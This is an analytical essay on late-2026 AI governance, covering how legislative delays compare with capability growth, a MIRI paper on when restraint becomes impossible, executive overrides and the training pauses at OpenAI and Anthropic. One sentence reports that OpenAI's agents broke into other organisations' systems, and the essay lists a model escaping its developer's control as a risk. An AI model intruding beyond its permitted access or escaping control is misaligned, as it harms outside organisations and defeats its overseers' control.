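In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was advancing at a "lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Events that autumn seemed to support him. After he and other AI executives called for a slower pace in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN reported that the House had one week left before a break that lasted until after the midterms. By 16 September the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

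Delays continue after a law passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's powers would start 18 months after enactment. Illinois has the same gap between signing SB 315 in July 2026 and requiring the first audits in 2028.

If a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. The table shows this factor for two doubling times.

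| Delay | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's SB 53, from signing to start | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | New York's RAISE Act, from signing to start | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 18 months | SAFE AI Act, from enactment to most powers | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | The same, if Congress first took six months to pass it | 64-fold | 11-fold |

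A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, and it might become dangerous early in that period or not at all. Changing the doubling time *d* by three months also changes the 18-month figure almost fourfold. The calculation assumes a constant growth rate, but power shortages, company pauses or the expectation of a new law could slow growth, and AI systems that help with research could speed it up.

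Efficiency gains can make a law's computing threshold outdated before the law takes effect. At the rates Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 5 to 465 in 18 months. If a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when a law passes, an equally capable model might take only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or even 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, when the law takes effect 18 months later, and would fall below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator with the power to lower the threshold could prevent this, but the law would then cover more companies.

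Legislators can shorten the delay by starting the simplest powers first. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halt orders could begin almost at once because they don't depend on standards that someone still has to write. But the act was not yet a bill when its sponsors published their outline on 19 November. One of them, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

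A decision to refuse a data centre also takes effect slowly. If Port Washington's council had refused the Vantage campus in 2025, the refusal would not have affected any model trained before 2028, when the first part of the campus should open.

Chatham House expects a substantive international system of AI governance to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. If the same is true of national laws, legislatures will pass most of them after the harm they might have prevented.

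### *The Closing Window*

Governments might also wait until restraint is no longer possible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and his August 2026 paper asks how this could happen. He starts from a particular scheme for stopping AI development, in which states ban training above a computing threshold, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. He then lists 15 developments that would make the scheme harder or impossible, in four groups:

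- Chips spread too widely for anyone to track them, or their owners learn to defeat the monitoring.
- Better methods let developers train dangerous models with few chips, or with chips scattered across many small sites.
- Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, because people depend on AI, companies grow too influential or states refuse inspections.

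Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are advances in method, since nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. The other three concern dangerous models. Training one takes thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government that acted after training would have to watch far more computers. It also could not rely on deletion, because the weights of the largest published models fill about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

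This strengthens the case for acting before training, the stage at which domestic institutions currently have the least power. It is also a reason to act early even if no model is dangerous yet. Barnett recommends relatively cheap preparations, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protecting employees who disclose risks.

The paper is less useful for deciding when to impose stricter rules. The reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he says there may be no sign that a point of no return is near. His advice to act early would therefore be the same in any year, and a legislature could not use it to judge whether a law that takes effect in 2029 would be too late.

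Koonin would say the window never existed, because he thinks AI lacks the physical chokepoints that made nuclear inspections possible. The concentration of chips is evidence against his view for now, at least for frontier training. His argument is stronger for published weights, which Barnett also thinks are almost impossible to control.

Both expect restraint to become less popular as AI becomes more useful. Koonin thinks doctors, farmers and other beneficiaries would make lasting limits politically unsustainable. He also wrote in June that domestic opposition was overwhelmingly about how people use AI and how much energy it needs, not about whether America should lead its development. Later polls make this less certain. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.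 But few of them have yet had to give up an AI product they rely on.

### National security and competition with China

Even a timely refusal fails if the executive overrides it, most likely on national security grounds. Courts defer to the government on military questions, and emergency orders can stay in force for more than a year before a court strikes them down, as they did at the Michigan coal plant. A president who thinks an AI law endangers the country can veto it, or appoint officials who won't use the powers it gives them. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also suggested he would not sign new rules, because existing powers were enough, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

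Koonin makes the best case for such an override. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution", arguing that AI brings military advantages and that an authoritarian state could promise to slow down and then continue in secret.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successor. A full 90-day delay to the successor would use up half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a 12-month one. The actual delay would be shorter because other research could continue, but each new frontier model would bring another wait.

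National security can also be a reason for restraint. The Trump administration relied on it to suspend Claude Fable 5, though LawAI, a legal think tank, criticised the suspension as improvised and without due process for the company. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls on chip exports because they fear China. Wiblin thinks China may already be able to steal the weights of American models. If he is right, training a stronger model before securing it could help China as much as the United States. He expects that export controls, a law requiring better security and perhaps incident reporting could win enough Republican votes to survive a veto.

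Congress can also limit the executive by law. Anthropic has given members a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would prevent another improvised suspension, but it would not force a commerce secretary to go to court. It would also override some state laws, which don't depend on the secretary to take effect.

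### The companies' own pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, which no public institution had managed to make a developer do. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

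On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it was delaying its next model. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

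Law explains very little of this. No American statute required either pause, unless a company had promised one in its safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. The prospect of regulation may explain somewhat more. Anthropic wants Congress to impose a waiting period on everyone, and its argument is more persuasive if it already has one itself. But neither company had much reason to fear a new federal law that autumn, because Trump seemed unwilling to sign one.

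The companies' own judgement is a better explanation, though safety may not have been their only motive. OpenAI had just seen its agents break into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic would lose a very valuable asset if someone stole its weights. Competition seems to have limited how far Anthropic went. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but adopted 14 days for his own company.

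A company can pause sooner than any institution can force it to, and it knows more about the model. It can also end the pause whenever it likes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It still accepts that the delay happened, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law made the company's account more credible, though it did not cause the pause.

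A pause at one company does not stop the others. Anthropic itself released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Alex Bores, Daniel Didech and Scott Wiener, who wrote the three state frontier laws, had asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Their laws gave them no way to require one. Such an agreement might need the government's approval, since competitors who jointly limit output risk breaking antitrust law.

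### Whether slowing AI by veto is desirable

Supporters of public vetoes argue that people should have a say in how much risk they bear, and that executives should not decide this alone. Deliberation can also improve the decision. Enow argues that the EU's long debate over the AI Act produced rules on bias and accountability that China's rapid deployment of AI lacks, and that countries need not choose between speed and democracy.

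Delay can also give legislators time to learn. Amodei writes that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because rules written too early might miss the most serious risks. But delay helps only if someone uses the time to study the right question. Researchers can examine a model during a 60-day wait before it helps build its successor, but they would learn nothing about it from a grid audit in Texas.

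Opponents point first to lost benefits. Koonin lists better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Suppose a year's delay postpones a treatment that would save 50,000 lives a year. If the delay also lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, it saves 100,000 lives on average, more than the treatment would have saved in that year. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it saves 10,000 and does more harm than good. Nobody can currently tell which of these estimates of the reduction in risk is closer to the truth.

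Vetoes can also be arbitrary. A council that refuses a site hurts the company that happened to apply, even if other companies' models are more dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told critics of his industry to worry about regulators too. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would hold a kill switch.

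Even people who want to slow AI development disagree over the concern about less accountable states. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Bernie Sanders on a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Their disagreement depends on whether careful developers can make such systems safe. Amodei believes they can, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026)). If Amodei is wrong, slowing down will not prevent a bad outcome, regardless of who builds these systems first.
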